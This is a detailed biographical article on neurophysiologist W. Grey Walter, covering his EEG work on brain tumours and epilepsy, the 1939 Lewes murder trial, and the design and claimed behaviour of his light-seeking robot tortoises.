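# W. Grey Walter: brain-wave research and robot tortoises

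## Walter's career from Cambridge to Bristol

William Grey Walter (1910–1977) was an American-born British neurophysiologist. He helped turn brain-wave recording into a method that hospitals could use, and in 1948 and 1949 he built two small wheeled robots, the "tortoises", which found their way by light and touch. His group in Bristol later discovered the contingent negative variation, a slow brain wave that builds up while a person waits for a signal. Louise Barrett (2022), in *The possible in the Life and Work of William Grey Walter*, calls him the father of biologically inspired robotics but says scholars have only recently rediscovered his work.

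### Some basic ideas

An electroencephalogram, or EEG, is a recording of the brain's electrical activity, usually from electrodes on the scalp. The signals are a few tens of millionths of a volt, so an EEG machine is mostly a set of amplifiers driving pens across moving paper. The easiest pattern to see is the alpha rhythm, a wave of about 8 to 13 cycles a second that is strongest at the back of the head when the eyes are closed. Some people have no alpha rhythm, and Walter was one of them.

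Hans Berger, a psychiatrist in Jena, published the first report of the human EEG in 1929. It attracted little interest until 1934, when Edgar Adrian and Bryan Matthews confirmed it at Cambridge. Their paper, "The Berger rhythm", traced the waves to the occipital lobes at the back of the brain. Other scientists took the confirmation seriously because Adrian had shared a Nobel Prize two years earlier.

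Conditioned reflexes and cybernetics also recur in Walter's work. A conditioned reflex forms when a neutral signal is repeatedly paired with one that already triggers a response, until the neutral signal triggers it too. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at food, and after hearing a bell before enough meals, they salivated at the bell. Cybernetics, named by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1947, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system's output returns to its input. Negative feedback steadies a system, as when a thermostat regulates a room's temperature, while positive feedback amplifies changes, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and produces a howl.

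### Cambridge, the Maudsley and Jena

Walter was the only child of two journalists: Karl Walter, a Briton who worked on the *Kansas City Star*, and Minerva Hardy, an American. The family left Kansas City for Britain in 1915. Father and son started making wireless sets together in 1919, before Britain had any broadcasting, and this hobby probably mattered as much to Walter's later career as his schooling. Ray Cooper, the last director of the institute where Walter spent most of his working life, writes in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* that Walter attended Westminster School from 1922, where he studied classics and then science, and King's College, Cambridge, from 1928. Walter took a third class in the first part of his natural sciences degree in 1930 and a first in physiology in the second part a year later.

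He stayed on at Cambridge to study nerves. A 1932 paper in the *Journal of Physiology* dealt with how fatigue changes the delay at the end plate, the junction where a nerve meets a muscle, and in 1935 the university accepted his MA dissertation on conduction in nerve and muscle. He also learned Pavlov's methods first-hand. Margaret Boden writes in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that he worked with a visiting team of Pavlov's students and met Pavlov briefly. But Walter himself recalled a single visitor, a Rockefeller fellow from Leningrad, whom he assisted for two years and whose apparatus he modernised.

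Walter failed to win a research fellowship at Cambridge, and he later said that extending the conditioning work there would have cost far more than anyone had to spend. Frederick Golla, a neurologist who directed the Central Pathological Laboratory at the Maudsley, a London psychiatric hospital, wanted to try the EEG on clinical problems. He had the patients but needed someone who could build the equipment, and in 1935 he hired Walter.

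As a physiologist of single nerves, Walter at first thought the electrical activity of the whole brain too inaccurate a measure to yield much information. According to the Science Museum Group, Golla backed his application for a Rockefeller travelling fellowship, which took him to Berger's laboratory in Jena. Back in London he built his own machines and within a year had used one to detect a brain tumour. Rhodri Hayward's *Papers (1917-1980) re the neuroscientific work of the Burden Neurological Institute* lists Walter's confidential nineteen-page report of 1938 to the Rockefeller Foundation on his first three years. The report covers the construction of the machine, how visual stimulation suppresses the alpha rhythm, and recordings from patients with tumours and epilepsy.

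### The Burden Neurological Institute

In 1939 Golla became director of the Burden Neurological Institute, a new research centre in Bristol, and brought Walter with him to run its physiology department. The institute was an independent unit that investigated and treated neurological, psychological and psychiatric disorders. The University of Bristol overstates Walter's post in *Grey Walter and his tortoises* when it describes him as "in charge" of the institute for more than thirty years.

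The institute owed its existence to Rosa Burden, warden of the charity that ran Stoke Park Colony, a Bristol institution for people with learning disabilities. In October 1936 the charity's trustees approved a plan for a research clinic on the colony's land. Hayward's catalogue includes the guarantee and covenant that Burden signed with the clinic's committee in 1938. The institute opened in May 1939, and she died the same year. It later received outside funding, including £100 from the Medical Research Council in 1940 for a portable EEG machine and £12,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation in 1947.

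War broke out four months after the opening. A letter of October 1939 concerns Walter's call-up to Admiralty Signals, but nearly all his catalogued wartime correspondence is about medical equipment. He built a portable two-channel EEG for civilian and military use. He also recorded the brain waves of American soldiers with head injuries at Frenchay Hospital, which was difficult because surgeons had fitted tantalum plates in their skulls. By his own account, he also used physiological tests to classify badly behaved children evacuated from the cities, and his interest in child development began then. Outside work, he served in the Home Guard.

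During the war, people also learned the electronics that brain recording needed. Charles Clayton Breakell, who had learned radar in the Royal Navy and was based at a mental hospital in Lancashire, registered for the institute's EEG course in September 1945. Harold Shipton, an electrical engineer, became Walter's main partner in building instruments.

David Saunders, in *Wired-up in white organdie* (2018), credits the institute with Britain's first trials of two treatments, both within two years of its opening. Walter was not equally involved in both. For electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to provoke a seizure, he worked on the machine itself. In August 1939 he was discussing the switching mechanism of a prototype with the Edison Swan company, and he pressed for portable equipment so that patients would not have to enter a room they might associate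 with something evil. Trials had begun by late September. He was still handling faulty machines and replacement parts in 1942 and 1943.

Leucotomy, or lobotomy, is the cutting of nerve fibres that connect the frontal lobes to the rest of the brain. F. W. Willway performed the first British leucotomy at the institute on 15 February 1941. According to Saunders, the psychiatrist Effie Hutton, the institute's first clinical director, organised much of the early surgery. Nothing in Hayward's catalogue connects Walter with the 1941 operation, but a 1959 photograph shows him and Cooper with the first patient to undergo a later form of leucotomy, in which surgeons destroyed small areas of tissue through electrodes left in the brain. The institute used that technique until 1985.

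### Instruments and a profession

Most of what Walter did at Bristol began with a new instrument. His 1943 frequency analyser separated an EEG into its component rhythms during recording. The toposcope of 1950 showed how rhythms at many points on the head compared in frequency and phase (whether their peaks coincided). Shipton's obituary, *W. Grey Walter* (1977), is affectionate and quite exact about the strengths and weaknesses of these machines. The filters in the early analysers were designed by instinct rather than mathematics and were "monstrous" by the standards of formal engineering, but they were stable and reliable. Walter could keep one in fine adjustment for weeks and never understood why other people could not.

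In 1943 Edison Swan offered Walter a retainer of £300 in exchange for all his inventions and ideas, and he accepted. By June 1946 he was complaining to the company that its delays in producing the analyser were damaging his reputation as a generous scientist. A list from February 1947 shows 16 orders and 37 enquiries for the six-channel EEG and analyser. According to a biographical notice of Mary Brazier from the IFCN, the international federation for clinical neurophysiology, she and Robert Schwab, who recorded brain waves at Massachusetts General Hospital, persuaded Walter to bring an analyser to Boston in 1946.

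Walter was just as active in organising the people who used such machines. The EEG Society grew out of an informal discussion group he started in 1942, according to the Science Museum Group's *The EEG Society*. He wanted Adrian as president. Adrian first rejected the idea of founding an electrophysiology society in wartime, and in August 1943 he said he was unwilling to take the post. He accepted in September, after Walter explained how little the job involved. Walter later organised the first international EEG congress, in 1947, and co-founded the journal *Electroencephalography and Clinical Neurophysiology*. Adrian remained a cautious ally. In a 1945 draft introduction to an EEG textbook, he attributed the field's growth to wartime experience and warned against the high expectations the technique had raised.

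### Papers, books and broadcasts

Cooper counts 170 scientific publications. They fall into a few kinds:

- Early physiology, such as the 1932 paper on nerve and muscle.
- Clinical EEG studies, beginning with tumours in 1936 and later including work on epilepsy and flickering light.
- Descriptions of apparatus, several of them in the trade journal *Electronic Engineering*.
- Articles on the robots, of which "An Imitation of Life" (1950) and "A Machine that Learns" (1951), both in *Scientific American*, reached the most readers.
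- Papers on the contingent negative variation, from 1964 onwards.

Two books also appeared under his name. *The Living Brain* (1953) was a popular science book that introduced many readers to the subject. *Further Outlook* (1956), published in the United States as *The Curve of the Snowflake*, was a novel that Cooper calls "not very successful". It uses a time machine to tell an optimistic history of the future up to 2056, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Walter, W Grey*, and plays with the Koch snowflake, a curve of infinite length that encloses a finite area.

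Walter may not have written either book. Boden quotes his eldest son, Nicolas, as saying that Walter found sustained work difficult and that Walter's father, Karl, wrote both from Walter's notes and conversations. This is one family member's account, and Cooper credits the books to Walter without comment. But it is believable, because Karl was a journalist and much of the material for *The Living Brain* already existed in spoken form; Shipton says the book grew out of radio talks. If Nicolas was right, the ideas in the book are still Walter's, but its exact wording is weaker evidence of what he would have claimed than the wording of his papers.

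Walter was a fluent talker in English, French, Italian and German. Allan Jones credits him with more than twenty broadcasts in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (2016), a study of early BBC radio programmes on machine intelligence. The first, "Mind and Machines", was broadcast in the west of England on 25 February 1948. Walter described a mechanical pet that would moan in the cold, come out in the evening to sit by the fire and give intruders electric shocks, and he challenged anyone to tell without prolonged observation whether it was alive. He had not yet started to build it, and none of the machines he built could do as much. Shipton, who knew this habit well, said Walter could "take the word for the deed", describing some things as finished when they existed only in his head.

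Geoffrey Jefferson, a leading neurosurgeon, replied on the air in September 1949 without naming Walter. He supposed that a real tortoise would find such a machine "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Jefferson had praised the institute's war work in a letter to Golla three years earlier, but he objected to what people were reading into the machines.

### Politics

Walter supported the communists before and during the Second World War, then moved towards anarchism and later syndicalism, which would put industry under the control of workers' unions. He belonged to the Peace Pledge Union in the 1930s and to the Bristol branch of the anti-nuclear Committee of 100 in the 1960s, though Cooper insists he was never a pacifist. His scientific work sometimes overlapped with his politics. In October 1945 Clementine Churchill, wife of the former prime minister, wrote to him about buying EEG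 apparatus for the Brain Institute in Moscow, and the Red Cross's Aid to Russia committee took up the purchase. By May 1947 the Soviet authorities were refusing to let a technician travel with the equipment. In its March 1963 issue, *Anarchy* magazine published his article on the development and significance of cybernetics.

### Networks, and the people in them

In *The Tortoise and the Love-Machine* (2001), Hayward, the historian who catalogued the institute's papers, finds a pattern in Walter's committees, contracts, broadcasts and machines. Hayward starts from the sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, who hold that scientists gain power by enlisting people and objects to support their arguments. Walter began as the expert in a technique that seemed useless and suspect, and eventually presented himself as a mediator in medical diagnosis, detective work, marriage counselling and even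 diplomacy, with the help of laboratory assistants, analysers and tortoises. Hayward thinks the sociologists' account is too narrow for Walter, because his network also reshaped his home life, his desires and his sense of who he was.

The correspondence with Edison Swan, Adrian and Moscow fits this reading well, but "self-styled" is an important qualification. Doctors did come to rely on the EEG, whereas its use in choosing a spouse was mostly confined to newspaper stories. Saunders notes that the institute's own researchers repeatedly rejected one popular application, telling journalists that brain waves could not reveal whether someone was lying.

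Hayward also quotes a passage from *The Living Brain* that compares handing over "tedious or controversial reasoning" to machines with the arrival of skilled servants in a humble household, which leaves the master brain free for its proper work. At Bristol, women did some of the work that left Walter free, but their part in it has been poorly recorded. Women held 42 per cent of the institute's recorded posts between 1950 and 1954, against 31 per cent of jobs in the national workforce, yet Saunders found that they wrote only 6 per cent of the nearly three hundred written items in its main papers.

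Vivian Dovey is the clearest case. She trained as a radiographer, joined the institute as a scientific officer and married Walter in 1947. The Science Museum Group's biography of Dovey credits her with a key part in using the EEG to find tumours beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and places her in the team that discovered in 1946 that flickering light could set off seizures in people without epilepsy. She co-authored papers on these subjects in 1944 and 1946. The only substantial entry on her in the institute's official history, which Cooper wrote with J. Bird in 1989, concerns her devotion to her husband after his road accident in 1970. Cooper's later biography of Walter describes her only as "a colleague for many years".

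Saunders bases much of the argument on photographs. In two from 1956, Walter stands adjusting the dials while Vivian Dovey sits in his shadow with a pen, studying the trace. Saunders reads this as a picture of thinker and technician, but reading the trace was skilled work, and a photographer's staging is weak evidence of who did what. Her name on the papers is better evidence, though a change of surname has made her harder to find there. She took the name Aldridge after she and Walter separated in 1960, and she is the V. J. Aldridge listed third of five on the 1964 *Nature* paper announcing the contingent negative variation.

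## Slow brain waves in the diagnosis of tumours and epilepsy

Walter made his name in London in 1936, three years before the Burden Neurological Institute opened in Bristol, so accounts that place his first work on tumours there are wrong. Golla was sending him patients from the Maudsley's wards, and Walter was finding the alpha rhythm and other normal patterns until one patient produced only slower waves. Walter suspected a fault in his equipment until Golla told him that the patient came from a neurological hospital, where doctors believed there was a brain tumour. *The first appearance of EEG evidence in a UK court of law* (Ken Barrett, 2024) gives this account, citing *The Living Brain*.

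In Cooper's version, doctors thought the patient had schizophrenia and discovered the tumour only after the EEG turned out to be abnormal. That would be more impressive, because doctors would have overturned a psychiatric diagnosis because of the EEG. The version with Golla is closer to an accidental blind test, since Walter saw that the trace was odd without knowing what the doctors suspected. The earliest account supports the version with Golla. In *Electro-Encephalography* (1940), Walter wrote in the third person that he "happened" in 1936 to record from a few patients suspected of having tumours. Cooper was writing decades later, though he may have had another of these early patients in mind.

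Cooper reports that recordings in the operating theatre confirmed the link between the slow waves and the tumour. Walter also located the source of the waves in several patients, who later proved to have tumours in or very near those places. He published the results in 1936 in a four-page *Lancet* paper, "The location of cerebral tumours by electro-encephalography".

Independent support for Walter's findings came slowly. Rowland Krynauw took up the EEG after reading Walter's first publication. In his Edinburgh thesis, *Concerning Electro-Encephalography*, Krynauw (1939) doubted the records in an early paper that claimed to confirm Walter's work. He counted only two sound confirmations, both recent, one by Gibbs and Williams in Boston and his own at Oxford. By that count, Walter overstated his support when he referred a few months later to "numerous other workers" who had confirmed his findings,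 but the findings held up.

### Credit for delta waves

Other researchers saw slow waves from damaged brains before Walter did. According to Brainclinics' *history of the eeg in the united states*, Herbert Jasper and Leonard Carmichael reported in 1935 that "one or two pathological cases" had waves of only 2 or 3 per second. They treated these as unusually slow alpha waves.

Berger had probably recorded from tumour patients before Walter did. Caeira, Caboclo and de Paola (2023), in *An appraisal to Hans Berger by the time of his 150th birthday*, list tumours, bleeding inside the skull and dementia among the conditions covered in his 1938 monograph. They write that the Nazi party forced him to give up EEG research in 1935, so the recordings are likely to be at least that old. The Science Museum Group credits Walter with the first detection of a brain tumour by EEG. That claim is easier to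 defend if "detection" means locating a tumour well enough for surgeons to check it.

Walter's discovery of delta waves therefore consists of naming them and showing what they meant for diagnosis. Shipton accurately credited him with discovering the "significance" of the rhythm. *The Electro-Encephalogram in Epilepsy* (1937), by Golla, Graham and Walter, used the name "delta" before Berger's monograph, which Caeira and colleagues credit with the name. Berger discovered and named alpha waves, which people sometimes credit to Walter.

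### How several electrodes locate a lesion

An EEG recorder measures the difference in voltage between two electrodes. If the pen moves, the voltage may have risen at one electrode or fallen at the other, and a single recorder cannot show which. Moving the electrodes does not help much, because the brain's activity may have moved in the meantime. Recording from several places at once solves this problem.

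Suppose electrodes A, X and B sit in a row on the scalp. Recorder 1 measures A minus X, and recorder 2 measures X minus B. The voltages below, in millionths of a volt, are invented to show what happens at the peak of a slow wave.

| Where the wave is strongest | A | X | B | Recorder 1 | Recorder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under X | 2 | 10 | 2 | −8 | +8 |
| Near A | 10 | 6 | 2 | +4 | +4 |

The pens move in opposite directions, or "out of phase", when the source lies under X, and move together when it lies towards one end of the row. The operator looks for two neighbouring lines that mirror each other and concludes that the source is near the electrode they share.

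According to Krynauw, Walter located disease by modifying a principle from Adrian and Matthews, who had used it to trace the alpha rhythm. Popular histories such as Cerebromente's *The History of the Electroencephalogram* credit Walter with using more electrodes to locate disease.

In *Traumatic Extradural Hæmorrhage. Part II* (1940), Walter explained the method using the case of a Bristol patient with a blood clot between the skull and the brain's outer covering. The only neurological signs of the clot's position were an exaggerated knee-jerk and an abnormal foot reflex, both on the left, which pointed to the right side of the brain. Walter recorded three lines at once. The top line showed normal alpha waves, so the areas above and behind the lesion were healthy. The middle and bottom lines showed delta waves at about three per second, only about ten millionths of a volt in size. These waves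 were out of phase, and the electrode shared by the two lines lay over the lower central part of the right hemisphere.

Further recordings gave the same position, and the centre of the clot was there. Professor Short, who reported the case with Walter, pointed out that a surgeon guided by the reflexes would have opened the skull much too high and missed the clot. The operation succeeded. The case is a good demonstration of the method, although Walter chose it because it had gone well.

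The recordings could also contain false signals, and Krynauw found eye movements the most troublesome source. He and Walter both saw a slow, regular wave in time with the heartbeat. Walter thought the wave might come from an artery inside the skull, but after several experiments Krynauw concluded that a blood vessel in the scalp was rocking the electrode.

### Why a silent tumour gives itself away

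Walter explained that the slow waves come from nerve cells near the tumour that it has disturbed. The tumour itself produces no brain waves. Cells at their normal work are mostly doing different things at any moment, so little of their combined activity reaches the scalp. Idle cells "mark time" together, and their signals add up to a visible alpha rhythm. Cells that disease has put out of action also keep time together, but more slowly, in what Walter called "a sort of funeral march".

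This account explains several of the method's failures. Dead cells produce no waves, so delta waves fade as damaged tissue dies or recovers. The patient with the clot had been ill for only a week, and Walter thought that without surgery the EEG would probably have returned gradually to "normal" within a few weeks. A slow-growing tumour may hardly disturb the surrounding tissue. When Walter's group missed a tumour, it nearly always turned out to be an astrocytoma, which he classed as benign. But a benign meningioma could cut off the local blood supply and produce waves as slow as those around a highly malignant growth. High pressure inside the skull could spread delta waves over the whole cortex and hide their source, though doctors could sometimes reveal it by injecting a concentrated solution that lowered the pressure.

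Walter acknowledged most of this in 1940. He told doctors to treat a normal EEG as inconclusive and said that attempts to deduce a tumour's depth, size and type from the EEG alone succeeded only occasionally. The alternative was to replace the fluid around the brain with air and take X-rays. The EEG was painless and safe by comparison, but it could not locate tumours below the cerebral hemispheres.

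In their 1944 paper, Walter and Vivian Dovey described waves of about 4 to 7 cycles a second in patients with tumours beneath the cortex, and named them theta waves. Until then Walter had used "delta" loosely, even for waves around benign tumours that were almost as fast as alpha, so some of the waves he called delta in his early papers would now be called theta. Caeira and colleagues attribute the term "theta" to Berger's 1938 monograph too, but it is usually attributed to Walter and Dovey.

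### Epilepsy between seizures

A seizure can be recorded only if the patient has one while wearing electrodes. Researchers at Harvard had already recorded seizures of petit mal, in which the patient briefly loses awareness. *Early History of Electroencephalography and Establishment of the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society* (Stone and Hughes, 2013) dates their report to 1935. Golla, Graham and Walter asked whether the EEG was also abnormal between seizures.

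The resting EEG was abnormal in about half of several hundred "persons complaining of fits". The abnormal waves looked somewhat like those around a tumour but were more regular, and they were most often at the front or back of the head. Drugs that controlled the seizures had little effect on the waves. If the resting EEG was normal, a few minutes of deliberate over-breathing usually brought out an abnormality, and in about one such patient in ten it also brought on a seizure. Many patients under twenty had abnormal traces, but few over forty did.

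Shipton credits Walter with seeing the importance of recordings made between seizures when most doctors were concentrating on the seizures themselves. Walter was not alone, since Berger's monograph also covered abnormal activity between seizures. The recordings were of great practical value because doctors no longer had to wait for an attack.

But Walter claimed more than his figures supported. In 1940 he called the EEG "a real positive test" that could distinguish true epilepsy from hysteria, at least in the young. The reliability of such a test depends on how often people without epilepsy have similar traces, and he gave no figure for that. He mentioned that some children whose only complaint was bad behaviour had abnormal EEGs. He considered this useful information for the psychiatrist, but it could equally have been a sign of false positives.

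### The Lewes murder trial

In 1938 a psychiatrist, L. A. Parry, contacted Walter after one of his talks and asked whether he had a portable machine. Parry was assessing a 46-year-old unemployed ice-cream salesman accused of strangling a four-year-old girl. The man remembered a blackness coming over his eyes and then nothing until he came to on a seat. The army had discharged him as medically unfit during the First World War, and he believed he had had about twelve epileptic fits at that time. His lawyers planned to argue that he had killed the girl during an epileptic episode.

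Walter took his new portable machine to Lewes prison and found slow waves over the prisoner's frontal lobes, as in other people with epilepsy. The trial opened on 8 March 1939. Barrett, who reconstructed the case from police files, newspapers and Walter's unpublished autobiography, thinks this was almost certainly the first time a British court had accepted EEG evidence.

Mr Justice Charles had to be persuaded to hear the EEG evidence. He compared the EEG to instruments that were supposed to detect lies, and objected that the man using it was "totally unqualified", meaning that Walter was not a doctor. The defence replied that Walter was a physiologist and qualified to operate the machine. After hearing the evidence, the judge called an article in that morning's *Daily Sketch* a gross contempt of court. It had described an "almost magical brainwave machine" and suggested that Walter had discovered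 the EEG. The judge threatened to cite both Walter and the editor, but dropped the threat when the editor apologised the next day.

The jury took ten minutes to find the man guilty but insane, and he was sent to Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. The EEG probably made little difference. According to the police file, the verdict was due to his history of epilepsy and the lack of a motive, which had forced even the prosecution's witnesses to accept the defence's explanation. An EEG recorded in prison could support a diagnosis of epilepsy, but could not show that he was having a seizure on the day of the killing. A senior officer said he doubted the police would hear any more about the machine in murder cases.

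Walter's memory of the affair was unreliable. In his autobiography he claimed he had only told the hospital secretary about his absence, and that the newspaper had made up its story from his publications. In fact he had given the reporter an interview and posed for a photograph while recording the man's brain waves. He also remembered the prisoner's EEG as suggesting temporal lobe epilepsy, whereas Barrett describes slowing over the frontal lobes. Nobody can check the trace, because Broadmoor's staff found no copy in the case records. Barrett acknowledges that Walter's serious head injury may have affected his recall.

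### The frequency analyser, flicker and the toposcope

At Bristol, Walter tried to extract information from the EEG that could not be seen by eye. His frequency analyser of 1943 measured how much activity the trace contained at each frequency. A strong alpha rhythm can hide a weaker theta rhythm in the same trace, but filters tuned to different frequencies can separate them. Arjoonsingh, Jamal and Ganti (2024), in *History and Evolution of the Electroencephalogram*, note that the machine produced a new analysis for every ten seconds of recording. The analysis lost detail within those ten seconds, so a short, strong burst and a weak, steady rhythm could give similar readings.

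Adrian and Matthews found that a flickering light could change the rate of the alpha rhythm within narrow limits. Walter, Dovey and Shipton took this up in 1946, using a strobe lamp with an adjustable flash rate and comparing the flashes with the brain waves that followed. Some subjects also reported visions, which Holmes (2017), in *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator*, connects with later ideas about mind control. Flicker was useful to doctors because, like over-breathing, it could provoke abnormal activity in a patient whose resting EEG looked normal. Shipton credits Walter with making it part of routine clinical practice. The results needed careful interpretation because people without epilepsy could also react to flicker.

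The frequency analyser could find the same rhythm in two places but could not show whether the waves rose and fell together. The toposcope added information about position and timing by displaying activity from many points at once on a simple map of the head.

### Tumours and epilepsy today

Doctors now look for brain tumours with CT and MRI scans, which show the tissue itself. Robin Kennett (2012), of the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford, writes that imaging made the EEG obsolete for structural brain disease. An EEG can still help when a patient with a known tumour may be having seizures.

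The *IFCN-endorsed practical guidelines for clinical magnetoencephalography (MEG)*, which cover recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, link slow theta and delta waves with drowsiness as well as disease. Delta waves are normal in deep sleep, and theta waves change during some memory tasks. A doctor therefore has to know whether the patient was awake before treating slow waves as a sign of damage.

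The EEG has lasted much better in epilepsy, where a scan may show nothing wrong, and Arjoonsingh and colleagues call it the cornerstone of diagnosis and treatment. Kennett describes a period when the test fell into disrepute because recordings missed too many cases and doctors read too much into minor abnormalities, and so diagnosed epilepsy in people who did not have it. Computerised recording later helped revive the test. Walter had warned in 1940 that a normal trace did not rule out epilepsy, but he was much less cautious about abnormal ones.

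## The robot tortoises and what Walter claimed for them

Walter traced the tortoises back to a wartime talk with Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who was studying the aiming errors of air gunners. Craik had come to Bristol to run some complicated curves through the institute's frequency analyser. Both men were interested in goal-seeking, as in a missile that steers itself to its target, and in scanning. A scanner sweeps one detector across a scene, picking up neighbouring things one after another. According to Boden, Craik suggested on this visit that the brain's electrical rhythms might be a scanner. Walter later said that the ideas of goal-seeking and scanning had combined into a plan for a model animal long before he turned his study into a workshop.

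Craik also favoured what he called the "synthetic method", building physical models to test ideas about the mind and nervous system. He died at 31 on the last day of the war in Europe, after a traffic accident while cycling through Cambridge.

### Two cells in place of ten thousand million

Walter thought it impractical to build a model with as many parts as the brain, which he estimated had ten thousand million cells, because it would be too big and expensive and use too much power. He wondered whether the brain's abilities came less from the number of its cells than from the "richness of their interconnexion". Owen Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), quotes this hypothesis from *The Living Brain* and argues that Walter built the tortoises at least partly to test it.

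Walter calculated that the number of ways to connect 1,000 elements is about 1 followed by 300,000 zeros. He seems to have treated every possible one-way link as either present or absent. A thousand elements have 999,000 such links, so there are 2 to the power of 999,000 combinations, which is roughly the number he gave.

For two elements, A and B, he counted seven modes. Here *a* and *b* are the behaviours that A and B produce.

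| State of the two elements | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Neither is active | None |
| Only A is active | *a* |
| Only B is active | *b* |
| Both are active independently | *a* and *b* mixed |
| A drives B | *b*, under A's control |
| B drives A | *a*, under B's control |
| Each drives the other | *a* and *b* alternately |

An observer could identify the first four by watching. Walter thought the observer would have to interfere with the system and cut the connections to identify the other three.

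A two-element robot could support the hypothesis only weakly, because it could show that a few well-connected parts are enough for varied behaviour, but not that real brains get their abilities this way. Much of the variety in the tortoises' behaviour also came from their motors and shells, and from the furniture they ran into.

### The Ratio Club and Norbert Wiener

In July 1949 John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital in London, wrote to Walter proposing a dining club for people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". This became the Ratio Club, whose 21 members included Alan Turing and the psychiatrist Ross Ashby. Bates barred professors so that nobody would feel inhibited. Boden dates the first meeting to December 1949, but Husbands and Holland, in *The Ratio Club* (2008), use Ashby's journal to place it on 14 September. Walter missed it because his son had just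 been born, which he called "the delivery of a male homeostat". He described the tortoises to the club on 15 December, the same month he showed them to the press. Thomas Gold, an astrophysicist, saw one demonstrated and wondered whether the same principle could make a lawnmower work by itself.

Walter had met Norbert Wiener in Boston in 1946 and was not impressed. He told Adrian in June 1947 that Wiener's views were "somewhat difficult to absorb", and that Wiener's group thought much as Craik had, "but with much less sparkle and humour". Professional rivalry may have played a part. *W. Grey Walter and Norbert Wiener* reproduces Walter's later recollection that Wiener had lectured on the theory of analysing brain waves while Walter's machine was already doing it almost next door. When Walter described the machine, Wiener fell asleep. They later became good friends, and Walter recorded an EEG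 during one of Wiener's naps, which showed deep sleep, though Wiener woke at once if anyone said his name.

### How a tortoise worked

Walter built the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949, according to the University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*. He worked in a back room at home with Vivian Dovey's help, using war-surplus parts and gearwheels from old clocks and gas meters. In 1951 Bunny Warren, an engineer at the institute, built six better ones, three of which went on show at the Festival of Britain.

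Each tortoise had three wheels. One motor drove the front wheel and another steered it, while the back wheels rolled freely. A photocell on the steering column always faced the same way as the front wheel, and a mask kept out light from other directions. The steering motor could turn the column in full circles, but only in one direction. The shell hung on a rubber mount, and a knock or a steep slope would shift it far enough to close a switch.

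Two valves, or glass amplifying tubes, took the place of nerve cells. Each valve operated a relay, an electrically controlled switch. The second valve amplified the output of the first, so a moderate light switched only the second relay, while a bright light switched both. Contact with an obstacle connected the output of the second valve back to the input of the first. This positive feedback made the valves oscillate about once a second, and while oscillating, they could not respond to light.

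Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to *The Living Brain*, gives the motor speeds:

| Situation | Driving motor | Steering motor | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Half speed | Full speed | Loops across the floor |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Runs with the wheel at a fixed angle |
| Bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Swerves away |
| Shell displaced | Alternates between half and full | Alternates between full and half | Turns and pushes in turn |

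During contact, the tortoise spent about a third of the time steering hard and pushing gently, and the rest pushing hard and steering gently.

Suppose a tortoise starts in a dark room with a lamp at the far end. It moves in loops until its photocell faces the lamp. The steering motor then stops and the driving motor goes to full speed. The front wheel is probably not pointing straight ahead at that moment, so the tortoise runs in a curve and soon loses the light. The steering motor starts again, and the photocell may have to make almost a complete turn before it faces the lamp again. Each correction leaves the tortoise facing more directly toward the lamp.

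Then the shell hits the stool. The tortoise butts, turns and recoils until it gets clear, or pushes the stool aside if it is light enough. The oscillation continues for about a second after the shell swings free, which carries the tortoise a little further from the stool. The photocell can then detect the lamp again. Halving the distance to the lamp quadruples the light reaching the photocell, and near the lamp the first relay switches too. The tortoise then swerves away and circles the lamp.

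### What the photographs show

Elmer and Elsie were unreliable, and the best-known film of them, a 1950 BBC newsreel, is poor evidence of how they behaved. Holland found that one tortoise did not respond properly to obstacles and that part of the film ran at double speed. Someone had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering for the final shot, in which the tortoise heads straight for its hutch.

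A set of photographs taken at Walter's house in late 1949 or early 1950 is more useful. Each tortoise carried a lit candle on its back, and a long exposure recorded its path as a streak of light. Holland compared the photographs with a typescript of captions from 1953 or later, which Walter either wrote or approved.

In the obstacle photograph, Elsie moves back and forth four or five times and then carries on to a distant candle. This fits the design, but the photograph cannot show whether Elsie stopped responding to the candle during the struggle, or whether it had the brief "memory" of the obstacle that Walter claimed. Another photograph shows Elsie circling a lamp. According to the caption, the bright light repelled the tortoise, so it was seeking the best light rather than the brightest. Holland points out that Elsie could have made the same track if it kept losing its aim and simply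 failed to reach the lamp.

#### Two equal lights

Walter claimed that the tortoises escaped the philosophical dilemma of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two identical piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. A tortoise's rotating photocell picks up one of two equal lights before the other, which breaks the symmetry. A tortoise with two fixed photocells would have followed a beam more accurately, but Walter thought it would be a worse "animal" because it would neither explore nor solve the dilemma. He said that Wiener's light-seeking robot, the "moth", would have run between the two targets and missed both.

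The photograph partly supports him. Elsie starts midway between two candles, goes to the left one and then crosses to the right one. But Holland could find no light in the right position to explain the second half of the crossing.

Walter called this free will "in the sense of unpredictability". In notes written around 1960, he described the whole system as deterministic and said that choosing between equal attractions took no mysterious power, "only an ability to change a point of view". That is a good answer to Buridan's puzzle, but it has little bearing on free will as most people understand it, since anyone who knew the photocell's starting angle and the machine's state could in principle predict the choice.

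#### The mirror dance

Walter had added a small headlamp to show when the steering motor was running, because the steering sometimes jammed. One evening a tortoise wandered into his hall, and he found it "dancing and squealing" in front of a mirror leaning against the wall. The headlamp went out whenever the photocell picked up a moderate light. When the photocell picked up the headlamp's own reflection, the headlamp went out, the reflection vanished, the headlamp came on again, and the cycle repeated.

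In *Scientific American* in 1950, Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this could reasonably conclude that it recognised itself. His explanation of the flicker is sound, but the conclusion is much too generous, because the circuit would have reacted the same way to any lamp that went out when the photocell detected it.

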